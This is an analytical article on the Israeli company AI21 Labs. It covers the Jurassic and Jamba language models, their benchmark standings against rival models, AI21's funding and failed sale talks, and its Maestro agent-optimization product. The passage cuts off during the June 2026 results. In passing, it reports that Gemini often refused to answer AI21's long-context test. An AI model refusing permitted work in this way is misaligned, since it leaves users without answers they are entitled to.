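# AI21 Labs compared with frontier AI developers, and its place in Israel's AI industry

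## Founding and a model the size of GPT-3, 2017 to 2022

AI21 Labs is an Israeli AI company in Tel Aviv. For most of its history it built large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and sold access to them in competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Its first family of models, Jurassic, dates from 2021 and its second, Jamba, from 2024. The company stopped selling models in May 2026. At the start, AI21 offered developers a model as large as any available to them from OpenAI, but it later fell behind.

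Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 in November 2017. Shashua ran Mobileye, the Israeli maker of driver-assistance chips that Intel had bought that year, and was also a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Shoham came from Stanford's computer science faculty and had worked at Google. Goshen was a startup entrepreneur. Shashua became chairman, and Shoham and Goshen became joint chief executives. They kept the company out of public view until October 2020, when it released its first product, Wordtune, a browser-based assistant for ordinary writers that suggested other ways to phrase a sentence as they typed. AI21 released its models after Wordtune, which it later closed.

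### Parameters, tokens and compute

Comparisons of language models from this period usually start with the number of parameters, the values in the network that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. GPT-3 and AI21's first models had context windows of about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages.

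Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it from the other two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train the network on one token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. For later designs that use only some of their parameters on any one token, such as Jamba, the calculation should count only the parameters used, called active parameters.

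### Jurassic-1

AI21 released Jurassic-1 in August 2021 in two sizes, Jumbo with 178 billion parameters and Large with 7.5 billion. The company described Jumbo in *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* as the largest model "ever released for general use by developers". Anyone could sign up and query it immediately, and customers could train a custom version on as few as 50 to 100 examples. Goshen later said in Calcalist's *AI21 Labs looking to challenge OpenAI in language model race* that no company before AI21 had opened such models to everyone without a waiting list.

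*Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021), AI21's own white paper from the launch, gives the technical details. The table compares its figures with GPT-3's. The number of training tokens for GPT-3 comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, and the last row applies the rule above.

| | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 178 billion |
| Layers | 96 | 76 |
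| Width of each layer | 12,288 | 13,824 |
| Vocabulary, in distinct tokens | about 50,000 | about 256,000 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Estimated training compute | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²³ |

AI21 used OpenAI's training settings and tried in part to reproduce its mix of training text, so the interesting differences between their models are the number of layers and the vocabulary.

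The choice of fewer, wider layers rests on a theory from Shashua's group at the Hebrew University. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) examines how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). It measures a network's capacity by its separation rank, which captures how well the network can model dependencies between different parts of its input. The paper proves that, up to a certain depth, this rank grows double-exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, so adding layers increases capacity far more. That threshold rises only with the logarithm of the width, and beyond it depth and width contribute about equally. In the paper's experiments, some networks were so deep for their size that shallower, wider networks of the same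 size outperformed them.

Levine and colleagues extrapolated from those experiments and judged GPT-3 to be such a network. They estimated that the best shape for a model with 175 billion parameters was 80 layers and a width of about 13,500. AI21 settled on 76 layers because the model also had to split evenly across its chips. The theory was a reasonable guide but still a projection, because the proofs cover a simplified network without non-linear steps and the experiments stopped at 48 layers. Lieber and colleagues don't report training a 96-layer model of the same size on the same data, so they could not show that the new shape made the model better. They did show that it was faster, since a chip can do the work within a layer in parallel but must process the layers one after another. On the same hardware, the wider design generated text up to 23% faster than GPT-3's, though it trained only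 1.5% faster.

The vocabulary was the bolder change. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, don't create tokens that span more than one word. AI21's also had single tokens for phrases such as "bank accounts" and "Higgs boson", so Jurassic-1 needed 28% fewer tokens than GPT-3 for the same English text. Because a model processes text token by token, Lieber and colleagues estimated that this alone could make it up to 1.4 times as fast. The same context window also held 39% more text.

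Jumbo's larger vocabulary also accounts for almost all of its three-billion-parameter lead over GPT-3, and so for the claim that it was the largest. Levine and colleagues give the number of parameters in a network's layers as 12 × layers × width², which comes to about 174 billion for both models. Jumbo needed another 3.6 billion to store its vocabulary, and GPT-3 only about 0.6 billion.

Training such a model was still a serious piece of engineering for a company that had raised about $35 million. The parameters alone filled more than 356 gigabytes of memory at a time when the largest GPU, the kind of chip on which developers train models, held 80. AI21 spread the work over more than 800 GPUs for many months. With 178 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule of thumb gives

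6 × (178 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations,

within 2% of the same estimate for GPT-3. And because Jurassic's tokens were longer on average, that compute took the model through more text, by something like the same 39% if the training mix resembled AI21's English samples.

Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, a ceiling about 300 times Jurassic-1's compute. The disclosure accompanied the publication of Kaplan's (2026) *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a record of how well Anthropic's successive models predict text. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the same figure in a statement covered in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some Claude models used considerably less compute than the ceiling, and a commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*,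 a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest to have used more. The ratio also does not measure the difference in ability, since McCandlish credits many of the recent gains to better algorithms.

### Whether equal size meant equal quality

In AI21's own tests, Lieber and colleagues ran Jumbo and GPT-3 on ten tasks, mostly question answering and common-sense reasoning, with no worked examples in the prompt. Both models averaged 66.7%, with Jumbo ahead on three tasks, tied on two and behind on five. Jumbo did better on a second measure, the probability each model gave to real documents. It beat GPT-3 on 16 of 19 collections of text, including computer code, legal opinions and email, but GPT-3 was ahead on books, philosophy papers and video subtitles.

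AI21 ran these tests on its own models. Before the launch, it would not say whether it would let outsiders audit the models' outputs, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*. In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues published a broad independent comparison, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which put 30 models from 12 organizations through the same tests. Until then, some well-known models had no tests in common. The Stanford project, called HELM, had 16 core scenarios, including question answering, summarization, document search and the detection of toxic comments. Every model got the same prompts, generally with five worked examples, and the team ran each test three times with different examples.

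Liang and colleagues ranked the models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons, across all scenarios and rival models, in which a model was the more accurate. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, won more than 90% of the time. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia came second, and Anthropic's model came third with only 52 billion parameters. A 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere, a Canadian startup that also sold models to businesses, was in the top five.

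Jurassic-1 Jumbo ranked at the bottom of the top ten, together with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model with open weights, meaning that anyone could download its parameters. The original GPT-3 was also in the top ten, so it must have ranked above Jumbo. Jumbo was somewhat behind OpenAI's 2020 model, despite matching it in size and compute, and well behind two models less than a third its size.

Liang and colleagues' main explanation is instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, often with human feedback on its answers. Apart from some smaller OpenAI models, only text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model had received it, and they came first and third. Instruction tuning cannot fully explain the results, because Cohere's model had none and also beat Jumbo. Better data or longer training may account for that, but too few developers had disclosed their training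 compute for Liang and colleagues to check.

The HELM result is compatible with AI21's draw, I would not lean hard on either alone, and the

 differences in method explain much of the gap. A win rate records who came out ahead and ignores by how much, so a string of narrow defeats produces a low rank. Prompt format matters enormously too: Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on one common-sense test when it judged each answer separately, and 30.2% when the prompt listed all the answers together. Faults in AI21's programming interface also kept Jumbo out of a few scenarios. On the other side, HELM undercuts AI21's best result. Liang and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to real documents is a poor guide, across model families, to its accuracy on tasks.

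HELM's usage records also allow a rough check on the tokenizer. Jumbo processed about 554 tokens per query and GPT-3 about 696, so Jumbo used about a fifth fewer, though the two sets of queries were not quite identical. Jumbo was still more expensive to use. At the prices of the time, Stanford's queries cost $10,926 on Jumbo, more than on any other commercial model in the study, compared with $8,440 on GPT-3 and $1,743 on Cohere's largest model.

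### Money up to the end of 2022

AI21 had raised about $118.5 million by the end of 2022: $9.5 million in seed money announced in January 2019, $25 million in November 2020, $20 million in November 2021 at a valuation of $400 million, and $64 million in July 2022. It had raised only the first two amounts when it released Jurassic-1.

OpenAI raised $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 alone, more than eight times AI21's total. Anthropic was founded in 2021, four years after AI21, but announced $124 million that year and $580 million in April 2022, together about six times AI21's total. Cohere's funding was much closer to AI21's, with $40 million in 2021 and $125 million in early 2022.

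Cohere's results make it hard to blame a lack of money for Jumbo's ranking in HELM. Cohere had raised more than AI21 but far less than OpenAI, and its model ranked higher than Jumbo with less than a third as many parameters. Money mattered more afterwards, because AI21 did not have enough to multiply its training compute every year or two.

AI21 released Jurassic-2 in March 2023 in three sizes, the largest again with 178 billion parameters. It was faster than its predecessor, handled languages other than English better and was better at following instructions, the skill that had separated the leading models from the rest in HELM. Calcalist reported AI21's claim that Jurassic-2 was the most advanced model of its kind in the world. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. That December, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a follow-up to HELM, evaluated Jurassic-2 alongside GPT-4 Turbo, Claude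 2.1 and open-weight models from Meta and the French startup Mistral.

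## Jamba and the choice of efficiency for business customers, 2023 to 2025

With Jurassic-2, in March 2023, AI21 was still trying to match OpenAI's models directly. A year later it released Jamba, a narrower offering that could process very long documents quickly on hardware a business could run itself.

### The case for efficiency

Goshen explained the reasoning in a talk at Calcalist's 2024 AI conference, covered in CTech's *Not just another scaled-up model*. He cited an Amazon report that only 6% of organizations had put generative AI into production, and he gave four reasons for the low figure. Models make things up and get basic arithmetic wrong, but present the results as correct. They don't explain their answers clearly, which matters in industries where errors are expensive. The transformer, the network design behind most models, is inefficient and had barely changed in seven years.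 Companies also don't want to upload contracts and trade secrets to a public cloud.

Jamba was meant to help with all of this. Goshen said that it could compare whole sets of documents, hallucinated less, and could run on customers' own servers. In an interview for CTech's *AI21 unveils upgraded long-context Jamba models for enterprises*, he added that AI21 cared more about reliable answers in fields such as health and finance than about creative writing. He expected private hosting to bring in significant revenue, and companies with revenues over $50 million had to buy a license to host the models themselves. He overstated the contrast with OpenAI and Anthropic when he said that they "target end consumers", since both also sold their models to businesses.

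Shoham co-wrote both technical papers on the models, *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) and *Jamba-1.5* (Jamba Team, 2024). *Jamba* warns that benchmarks "correlate only partially with what matters in real applications" and encourage developers to game them.

A more efficient design lowers costs and makes private hosting easier, but it solves only some of the problems Goshen raised, which weakens the case for it. Whether a model invents facts or fails at multiplication depends mostly on how capable it is, and the companies with the largest training budgets had the advantage there. Goshen's other answer was to build systems around models to check and plan their work, an approach AI21 later sold as Maestro.

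AI21 continued to build large models. Jamba 1.5 Large has 398 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Jurassic-1 Jumbo, although only 94 billion of them are active.

### How Jamba works

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention combines information from each token with information from the tokens before it, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the result. For each token, the model computes a key, which determines how closely the token matches a later one, and a value, which contributes to the later token's result in proportion to that match. The model stores these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with every token. The model must also compare each new token with more earlier ones, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. In Amplify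 Partners' *How AI21 Labs Builds Frontier Models For The Enterprise, With Ori Goshen* (2025), Goshen makes this point about inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Mamba, a state-space model design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, avoids the growing cache. Each Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, called its state, and updates it with each token, so memory use and work per token stay constant as the text grows. But a fixed-size summary loses detail, and the layer is poor at retrieving exact wording from far back in the text.

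Jamba combines attention and Mamba layers. Lieber and colleagues arranged the network in blocks of eight layers, one with attention and seven with Mamba, and stacked four blocks to make 32 layers. They chose the ratio by experiment, training models of 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. On a summary score for several benchmarks, the pure attention model scored 36.4 and the pure Mamba model 36.1. Hybrids with one attention layer for every three or every seven Mamba layers both scored 37.2, so AI21 chose the one-to-seven ratio, which needed less compute.

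Another test suggests why so few attention layers were enough. Asked to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" after seeing some examples, the pure Mamba model often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" instead. It scored 48.8, against 84.1 for pure attention and 90.9 for the hybrid. Lieber and colleagues suspect that Mamba alone has difficulty copying a pattern from its prompt. In the hybrid's three attention layers, they found 12 components that seemed to do this copying by attending to the examples' labels just before the model gave its own. They call this evidence anecdotal, and the models were small.

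The last component is mixture of experts. In every second layer, Jamba replaces the single MLP with 16, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token. The first Jamba therefore uses only 12 billion of its 52 billion parameters for each token. In a test on models built from a 7-billion-parameter design, adding experts raised the summary benchmark score from 36.6 to 38.1.

Jamba 1.5 Large uses the same design with nine blocks, or 72 layers. AI21 also tried Mamba-2, a newer and faster version of Mamba, but found that the original worked better when combined with attention.

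### What the design saves in memory

The size of the cache follows from a short formula. For each token, an attention layer stores

2 × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 is for keys and values. Heads are parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own keys and values or sharing them with others. With 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, that comes to

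2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token.

The cache for a context of 256K tokens (262,144) therefore takes almost exactly 1 GB per attention layer, and its size in gigabytes equals the number of attention layers. AI21's two papers list the same figures.

| Model | Attention layers | Cache by the formula | Cache in AI21's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba (first version) | 4 | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 32 GB | 32 GB |
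| Jamba 1.5 Large | 9 | 9 GB | 9 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88 | 88 GB | 88 GB |

Mistral's Mixtral, the closest match to the first Jamba in size, has a cache eight times as large. But a model's parameters also need memory, and the first Jamba's take up 52 of the 80 GB on a large GPU when stored at one byte each. On one such GPU, Jamba could handle texts of up to 140,000 tokens, only twice Mixtral's limit.

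The same calculation is less favorable to Jamba 1.5 Large, because its idle experts still occupy memory. AI21 had to store most of the parameters at one byte instead of two to fit the model on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, needs a 44 GB cache at its maximum length of 128K tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Jamba. With parameters at one byte each, a single request of that length needs about 167 GB on Mistral's model and at least 402 GB on Jamba. Each additional request adds only its cache, so Jamba needs less total memory only when about seven or more such requests run simultaneously. It therefore suits a busy service reading many long documents much better than a company with one server and a few users.

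In AI21's tests, the first Jamba generated text about three times as fast as Mixtral at a context length of 128K tokens, but at about the same speed at short lengths.

### AI21's own comparisons

The first Jamba came out in March 2024 with open weights and a license that allowed any use. Lieber and colleagues describe its quality as comparable to Mixtral's. Of their 13 standard benchmarks, Jamba was ahead on four, level on one and behind on eight. It was furthest behind in programming and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But it was three times as fast as Mixtral on long texts, and many customers might have accepted the lower scores in exchange for that speed.

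AI21 released Jamba 1.5 in August 2024. Jamba 1.5 Large scored 65.4 on Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to grade answers to 500 difficult user requests. Two models released the month before, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2, scored 55.7 and 70.4. On WildBench, a similar test, Jamba scored 48.5, slightly behind Llama (49.8) and well behind Mistral (56.3). Jamba also trailed both models on general knowledge. The gap was larger on programming, where Jamba solved 71.3% of problems and Mistral solved 92%. AI21 chose open-weight models of similar size for these comparisons and left out the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

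Jamba 1.5 Large had its strongest result on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding facts hidden in a long text. It scored 95.1 at 128K tokens, where Llama 3.1 70B fell to 66.6 and Mistral Large 2 to 23.7, and 93.9 at 256K. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly matched it at 128K but dropped to 65.1 at 256K. AI21 ran Gemini's 256K test itself, and Gemini often refused to answer, so the score may be a poor measure of how well Gemini could read the text.

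AI21 Labs released Jamba 1.6 in March 2025 and said it was better than leading open models from Cohere, Meta and Mistral. Jamba 1.6 scored 76.5 on Arena-Hard, against 65.8 for Llama 3.3 70B and 33.1 for Cohere's Command R+, according to company figures that DeepBenchmark's *Jamba 1.6 Large* reproduces. A week after the release, Cohere replaced Command R+ with a much stronger model, Command A. AI21 released Jamba 1.7 in July and said it followed instructions better and grounded its answers better in the supplied text.

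### Outside tests

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs models through a common set of tests and combines the results in an Intelligence Index. It has changed the tests several times, so scores from different versions are not comparable. On the version in use in spring 2026, Jamba 1.5 Large scored 10.7 (Dataconomy, *Jamba 1.5 Large*), Jamba 1.6 Large scored 10.6 (Dataconomy, *Jamba 1.6 Large*), and Jamba Large 1.7 scored 10.9 (Design for Online, *AI21*). Both sites republish Artificial Analysis' data.

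AI21's best model had hardly improved in almost a year of updates, although its Arena-Hard score, by AI21's own measurement, rose by 11 points over part of that period. A plausible explanation is that Arena-Hard uses another model to judge answers, and a developer can raise the score with further training on style and following instructions, without making the model better at science or mathematics.

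The table compares the 2025 Jamba models with others from about the same time. Each row uses a single test or a single version of the index.

| Measure | Jamba | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on long documents | Large 1.7: 17.3% | OpenAI o3: 69%; xAI Grok 4: 68% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Large 1.7: 39% | Mistral Medium 3: 57.8%; Cohere Command A: 52.7% |
| Index, spring 2026 version | Large 1.7: 10.9 | Mistral Medium 3: 18.8 |
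| Index, October 2026 version | Large 1.7: 6 | Cohere Command A: 7 |
| Index, autumn 2025 version | Reasoning 3B: 34 at most | OpenAI GPT-5: 68; Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 63; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 60 |

The long-document result is the most damaging, because AI21 had designed Jamba for this work. Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote 100 questions that require a model to combine information from several places in a set of company reports, legal papers or government consultations. The sets averaged about 100,000 tokens. People given the same documents typically got 40 to 60% right at the first attempt. The firm concluded that simple retrieval tests greatly overestimate how well models handle such work. RULER is more varied than the simplest of those tests, but most of its tasks are still retrieval. Jamba could evidently find a sentence in a very long text, but it was much worse at reasoning from several sentences.

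o3 and Grok 4 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and Jamba Large 1.7 is not. That accounts for some of the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Jamba 1.7 Large Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* makes the fairer comparison, with other large open-weight models that don't reason in this way. Their median score is 12, twice Jamba's estimated 6. Cohere, which sold to the same kind of customer, did only slightly better on that version of the index, as Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Command A* records. Command A has less than a third of Jamba's parameters, however.

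Mistral was further ahead, with Medium 3 clearly leading Jamba on both the index and the science questions in Design for Online's *Mistral*. Design for Online's *Cohere* also puts Command A ahead of Jamba on the science questions. For the leading American companies, the index scores nearest in date are for models four or five months newer than Jamba Large 1.7. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists GPT-5.2 at 51, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48 on version 4.0.

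Jamba Reasoning 3B, from October 2025, had a different purpose. It has 3 billion parameters and can run on a laptop or a phone. AI21 Labs claims in *AI21 Jamba Reasoning 3B GGUF* that the model has better combined scores than small models from Google, Meta and IBM. Artificial Analysis' *Jamba Reasoning 3B* gives its results on eight of the ten tests in the autumn 2025 index. It did best at following instructions (52.4%) and poorly on competition mathematics (10.7%) and long documents (6.3%). Its average across the eight tests is 18%. If the index weights its tests equally, perfect scores on the other two would bring the total to about 34, half of what Artificial Analysis (2025) reported for GPT-5. A model of this size would not be expected to match GPT-5, and the relevant comparison for AI21's purposes was with other small models.

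### Whether efficiency stayed an advantage

By mid-2025, AI21 no longer had a price advantage, at least for its large model. Jamba Large cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Çıtak (2025), in *Mistral Medium 3 destroys others in benchmarks*, gives Mistral's prices as $0.40 and $2, for a model with better scores. At these list prices, a customer buying access over the internet would have paid four to five times as much for Jamba Large, the weaker model. List prices include whatever margin a company chooses, so they don't prove that Jamba was more expensive to run.

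Private hosting was no longer a clear advantage either. According to Microsoft's *cohere-command-a*, Cohere's Command A can run on two GPUs and accepts inputs as long as Jamba's. Jamba 1.5 Large needed eight GPUs for inputs of the maximum length. Cohere doesn't specify the input length for its two-GPU figure, and long inputs would narrow the difference.

The hybrid design did much better in other developers' models than in AI21's. An October 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer blog about speeding up hybrids lists as examples NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. That Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of Jamba Large's total. A hybrid design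 therefore did not prevent high scores, and Jamba's low scores must have come mainly from something else, most likely its data and training.

Hybrid models existed before Jamba. Lieber and colleagues list several, including H3, a state-space model with two attention layers that reached 2.7 billion parameters, and StripedHyena, which had 7 billion but performed worse than Mistral's model of that size. Gu and Dao had also tried alternating Mamba with attention and saw only a slight benefit. AI21 Labs announced Jamba as the first hybrid of its kind at "production-grade scale", which is accurate if it means the first large and competitive model to combine Mamba with attention. AI21 also added mixture of experts, and published the model's weights and its experiments on the ratio of attention to Mamba layers.

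Later hybrids also combine many layers that have a fixed-size memory with a few that use full attention, but they often differ from Jamba in other ways. Nvidia's Nemotron models use Mamba-2, the version AI21 had tested and rejected. They also treat the MLP as a separate layer, as in the 52-layer Nemotron 3 Nano model that *One-Forward-Pass Readout Engine for TensorRT-LLM* describes, whereas Jamba attaches one to every attention or Mamba layer. Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model, replaces Mamba with a form of linear attention, which compresses the past into a fixed-size state using a different update rule. It is hard to establish how much AI21 influenced any of these teams. Nvidia researchers published their own hybrid experiments, with a similar ratio, within three months of Jamba, so others might well have arrived at the design without AI21.

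Being early also had a drawback, because the software that runs language models was built for transformers. A Mamba layer overwrites its state as it reads, so the software can't easily return to an earlier point in a text (PyTorch, 2025). That complicates common shortcuts, such as reusing the computation for an opening that two requests share. In April 2026, Lucchesi and Hu were still adapting vLLM, a popular serving program, to split the work on hybrids between machines (*Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*, 2026). Lieber and colleagues had expected Jamba's speed advantage to grow as engineers optimized for the new design. Much of that optimization came after larger companies had adopted hybrids, and it helped their models as well.

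By 2026 a developer could convert an existing transformer into a hybrid instead of training one from scratch. *Priming*, an Amazon paper (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to do this. AI21 kept working on its own models, and its last family, Jamba2, was again for businesses that wanted reliability. But from August 2025 the company also offered Mistral's models to Maestro customers.

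## Funding, failed sale talks and the end of model sales, 2023 to 2026

By August 2025, when AI21 began offering Mistral's models to its customers, it had gone almost two years without closing a funding round. It had announced the last one in August 2023, raising $155 million from investors including Google and Nvidia at a valuation of $1.4 billion. That was more than twice its previous valuation of $664 million, according to the Globes article *Amnon Shashua*. A week after the announcement, Shoham said in VentureBeat that AI21 usually won when it competed with OpenAI for business customers (*AI21 Labs co-founder says we usually win when competing with OpenAI*).

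AI21 raised more money that autumn. Intel Capital's November 21 press release, *AI21 Completes $208 Million Oversubscribed Series C Round*, lists the completed round at $208 million and AI21's total funding since 2017 at $336 million. The rounds AI21 had announced individually add up to about $10 million less than the $336 million total.

### The round that never closed

Some later articles give a total of $636 million. The extra $300 million comes from a May 10, 2025 headline, listed in Calcalist's *AI21 Labs*, that the company was raising that sum with backing from Google and Nvidia. By December, Calcalist was describing the money as already raised, at about the 2023 valuation, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could acquire LLM startup AI21 Labs for $3B* (2025) repeated this. In July 2026, אורבך (2026) still used the larger total in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*, on the Israeli news site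 ynet.

The $336 million figure is correct. In May 2026, Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* corrected the newspaper's earlier account and reported that AI21 had never received the $300 million. AI21's explanation at the time was that investment talks had turned into sale talks. AI Engineer's *AI21 Labs*, a profile checked against company sources in August 2026, also gives $336 million.

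### Nvidia, then Nebius

Nvidia was the first serious potential buyer. At the end of December 2025, Calcalist reported advanced talks at $2 billion to $3 billion. In January, Shashua confirmed that AI21 was talking to Nvidia and other possible buyers. The talks reached senior levels but failed.

Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* estimated that AI21 had about 200 employees at the time and annual revenue of about $50 million. The reported price was therefore $10 million to $15 million per employee, or 40 to 60 times annual revenue. Sales alone would hardly justify that price, and most observers thought Nvidia mainly wanted the researchers.

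In April 2026 The Information reported that AI21 was negotiating a sale to Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out data centers for AI and was founded by former executives of the Russian search company Yandex. Nebius had a market value of $32 billion, and Nvidia had said it would invest $2 billion in it, according to Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs*. Earlier that year Nebius had bought Tavily, another Israeli startup, for up to $400 million as part of a plan to offer customers a complete platform for agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Maestro, AI21's software for planning and tuning agents, would have fitted into that plan.

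AI21's shareholders still wanted $2 billion to $3 billion, and no buyer would pay it.

### May 18, 2026

On May 18 AI21 announced that the sale talks with Nebius were over and that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees. It would also stop selling models, halt the development of Jamba and focus entirely on Maestro. The company's reason, quoted in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*, was that its models were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". Most of the remaining employees worked in research and product development, and Globes reported that they would keep improving both Maestro and the company's language-model algorithms.

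AI21 had already stopped developing Wordtune, its writing assistant, in April 2025. The product stayed on the market for some time, and Contrary Research's *AI21 Labs* still listed it that August, with 10 million users.

Accounts differ on what AI21 and Nebius agreed instead of a sale. Calcalist's sources describe something close to an acquihire, a deal in which the buyer pays mainly for the staff. They say Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team, which would move into its Tel Aviv offices. AI21 calls the agreement a commercial partnership, under which Nebius builds Maestro into its cloud services. AI21 announced contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with several large customers, including Nebius. Both companies have denied that the agreement was a sale or an acquihire, and AI Engineer describes it as technology licensing.

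These accounts overlap. In both, Nebius pays AI21 and can use what AI21's engineers build, and a contract for software that still needs a lot of work can look much like a contract for the engineers' time. AI21 remained a separate company, and Shoham and Goshen were still running it in November. That counts against a disguised takeover, but the payment could still have been mostly for the engineers' time.

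### AI21 beside its competitors

The table shows how far apart the companies were by the first half of 2026. The revenue figures for AI21, Cohere and Mistral are industry estimates that Calcalist published in May. The Cohere and Mistral figures are run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a full year, so a growing company's run rate is higher than its actual sales over the past year. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own figures early in the year.

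| | Money raised | Valuation | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | $336 million in total | $1.4 billion (2023) | under $50 million |
| Cohere | more than $2 billion in total | $7 billion | about $200 million |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion in September 2025 alone | about $14 billion | about $400 million |
| Anthropic | $30 billion in February 2026 alone | $380 billion | about $14 billion |
| OpenAI | $110 billion in February 2026 alone | $730 billion before the new money | more than $20 billion |
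| Google | pays for AI out of its own profits | part of Alphabet, a listed company | more than $400 billion, for all of Alphabet |

Calcalist's article incorrectly gives Mistral's total fundraising since 2023 as "roughly $300 million". Mistral raised €1.7 billion in its September 2025 round alone, the same round that set the valuation of about $14 billion the article also cites.

Anthropic raised about 90 times as much in a single round as AI21 did in its whole history. AI21 had no realistic way of matching that, so Cohere and Mistral are more useful comparisons. Both sold models to businesses, as AI21 did, and each had at least four times AI21's revenue. Investors valued each of them at about 35 times its later run rate, and at a higher multiple of its sales at the time. AI21's owners were asking for at least 40 times revenue, although its sales had stayed under $50 million for several years.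 A buyer could reasonably pay that multiple for a fast-growing company, but AI21 was not growing fast.

AI21 also did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the main voluntary safety agreement among model developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Mistral, pledged to publish how they would assess severe risks from their most capable models and at what point they would hold a model back.

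### How Maestro works

The product that AI21 kept deals with a problem that Shoham had been describing for years. In Globes' *Yoav Shoham* he said that a business tool which is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is useless. Agents make this worse, because errors accumulate over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that ten steps in a row all succeed is

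0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A developer can improve those odds by using a stronger model or better tools, trying the same step several times, or checking the result. Each of these takes more money or time. Ten models, five sets of tools and four strategies give 200 combinations, too many for a person to try by hand whenever a new model comes out.

Maestro automates the search. According to AI21's explanation in Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*, the software first learns to predict each combination's cost and chance of success, then runs simulations to find the best one. Usually no single combination is best on every measure, because the most accurate is rarely the cheapest. Morag's post on AI21's blog, *Reaching SOTA Without Breaking the Bank*, describes the output as a Pareto frontier, the set of combinations that no other combination beats on every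 measure.

Suppose one setup solves 60% of tasks at $1 per attempt, a second solves 55% at $0.30 and a third solves 50% at $0.50. The third is off the frontier because the second is cheaper and solves more tasks. The second costs about $0.55 per solved task and the first about $1.67, so the first is worth its price only where failures are expensive for the customer.

Predictions like these need a lot of data. Sternbach reports in *How to scale agentic evaluation* that AI21 ran more than 200,000 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, or about 400 runs per problem.

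### The June 2026 results

Two and a half weeks after the layoffs, AI21 published a result on SWE-rebench, a benchmark for coding agents. Each task is a real problem from a public software project, and the agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that gathers candidate tasks, works out how to install each project, confirms the installation by running it and rates task quality. The pipeline had produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. Automation makes it practical to keep adding recent problems, which are less likely to be in models' training data.

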